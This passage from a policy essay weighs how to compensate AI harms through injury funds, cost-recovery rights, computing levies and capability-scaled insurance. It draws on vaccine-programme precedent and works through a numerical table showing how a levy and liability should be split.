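How much proof a fund requires matters as much as how much money it has. The vaccine programme's table of presumed injuries makes claims fairly easy to win. A separate federal programme for emergency vaccines and drugs has no dedicated tax, no judges, and no such table for COVID-19 vaccines. By March 2026 it had found 135 of 7,423 decided claims eligible for payment, according to KFF. The two programmes receive different kinds of claims, so the proof required can't explain all of the difference in their results. Still, an AI fund that made victims prove their case in full would probably help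 few of them.

Easy proof creates a different risk, because someone has to decide which harms qualify. In fiscal 2011 and 2012 the vaccine programme dismissed more than 4,300 claims, mostly after it found no credible evidence that vaccines cause autism. The health secretary can propose changes to the table, subject to outside review and public comment. The current secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a vaccine sceptic, has promised to overhaul the programme. In October 2026 the department announced a plan that includes paying doctors who report suspected side effects (Alvarado (2026), in *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting*). AI companies and their opponents would put similar pressure on an AI fund's list of harms.

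On its own, a fund paid for by a levy gives developers no reason to be careful. It would help to give the fund the same right as the oil fund to recover its costs from the party responsible. A fund that had paid 50 victims $20,000 each could bring a single $1 million claim once investigators identified the model, even though a lawsuit costing $50,000 would not have been worthwhile for any one victim. The fund could also charge a higher levy to developers that keep no record of how people use their models, since developers could otherwise easily avoid claims by destroying records.

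Some of the money from a levy could go towards making harm easier to trace. Faivre and Cen suggest, for example, that a tax on data centres' water or energy could pay for a database of mental-health incidents linked to chatbots.

### Insurance that grows with capability

Weil's compulsory insurance would base the required cover on how dangerous a model's capabilities are, which gives the developer an incentive to score low when those capabilities are measured. It could test the model without the tools or long running time that customers will have, then enable them after the policy starts. The insurer would want to repeat the tests because it has money at stake, but it would need access to the model and people who can evaluate it.

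If the required cover jumps from $1 billion to $10 billion at a particular test score, a developer just above that score gains a great deal from doing slightly worse. If cover rises steadily with the score, scoring one point lower saves the developer little.

Weil would also accept a company's own capital instead of an insurance policy, but the coal bankruptcies show that a company's size is poor evidence that it will be able to pay. Regulators would have to make the company set aside assets it can't spend on anything else, and resist pressure to relax the rule in good years. A levy would still have to cover harm that never leads to a claim.

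### A worked split

Suppose that developers have to pay damages for 30% of the expected harm from running AI models. If the average harm is $1.00 per hour of computing, the average developer expects to pay 30 cents in damages, and the levy should be the other 70 cents.

Officials can't observe the 30%, because most harm that never leads to a claim leaves no record. Private settlements hide some of the harm that does lead to claims, and developers will argue that the true share is higher. The table shows what three developers pay per hour if the true share is 30% and officials estimate it correctly, underestimate it or overestimate it.

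| Developer | Harm per hour | Expected damages | Total if officials estimate 10% (levy of 90 cents) | Total if they estimate 30% (levy of 70 cents) | Total if they estimate 80% (levy of 20 cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | $0.40 | $0.12 | $1.02 | $0.82 | $0.32 |
| Average | $1.00 | $0.30 | $1.20 | $1.00 | $0.50 |
| Careless | $2.00 | $0.60 | $1.50 | $1.30 | $0.80 |

With the correct estimate, the careful developer still pays about twice the harm it does, because the levy is based on the average. An estimate of 10% raises the overcharge from 42 cents an hour to 62. The careful developer pays too little only if officials think that more than 72% of harm leads to a claim. In general, a developer pays too much if its harm per hour is below

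t / (1 − p)

where t is the levy and p the true share.

The careful developer pays 48 cents less than the careless one in all three cases. That difference comes entirely from liability, so setting the levy too high or too low doesn't change the reward for becoming more careful. It does change how much computing each developer does, and a levy that is far too high could drive careful developers out of business. Letting developers deduct the damages they pay from their levy would be a mistake, because it would remove the 48-cent difference.

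The right levy may also differ from place to place. Faivre and Cen note that the US Congress can pass tax bills with a simple majority through budget reconciliation, while other bills often need more votes. A national levy might therefore pass while liability stays mostly under state law. If 50% of harm leads to a claim in one state and 10% in another, the levy per dollar of harm should be 50 cents in the first and 90 cents in the second. A national rate of 70 cents would be too high in the first and too low in the second.

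Officials could refund 42 cents an hour to developers certified as careful, so that a careful developer's payment equaled the harm it caused. But a careless developer that got the certificate would pay only 88 cents for $2.00 of harm. Suppose half of all developers are careful, a fifth are average and three tenths are careless, and that they all respond to price in the same way. Since the loss grows with the square of the gap between payment and harm, the refund would reduce the total loss as long as fewer than about 38% of careless developers obtained a false certificate. The true limit is probably somewhat higher, because this calculation ignores the incentive an honest certificate would give developers to become careful.
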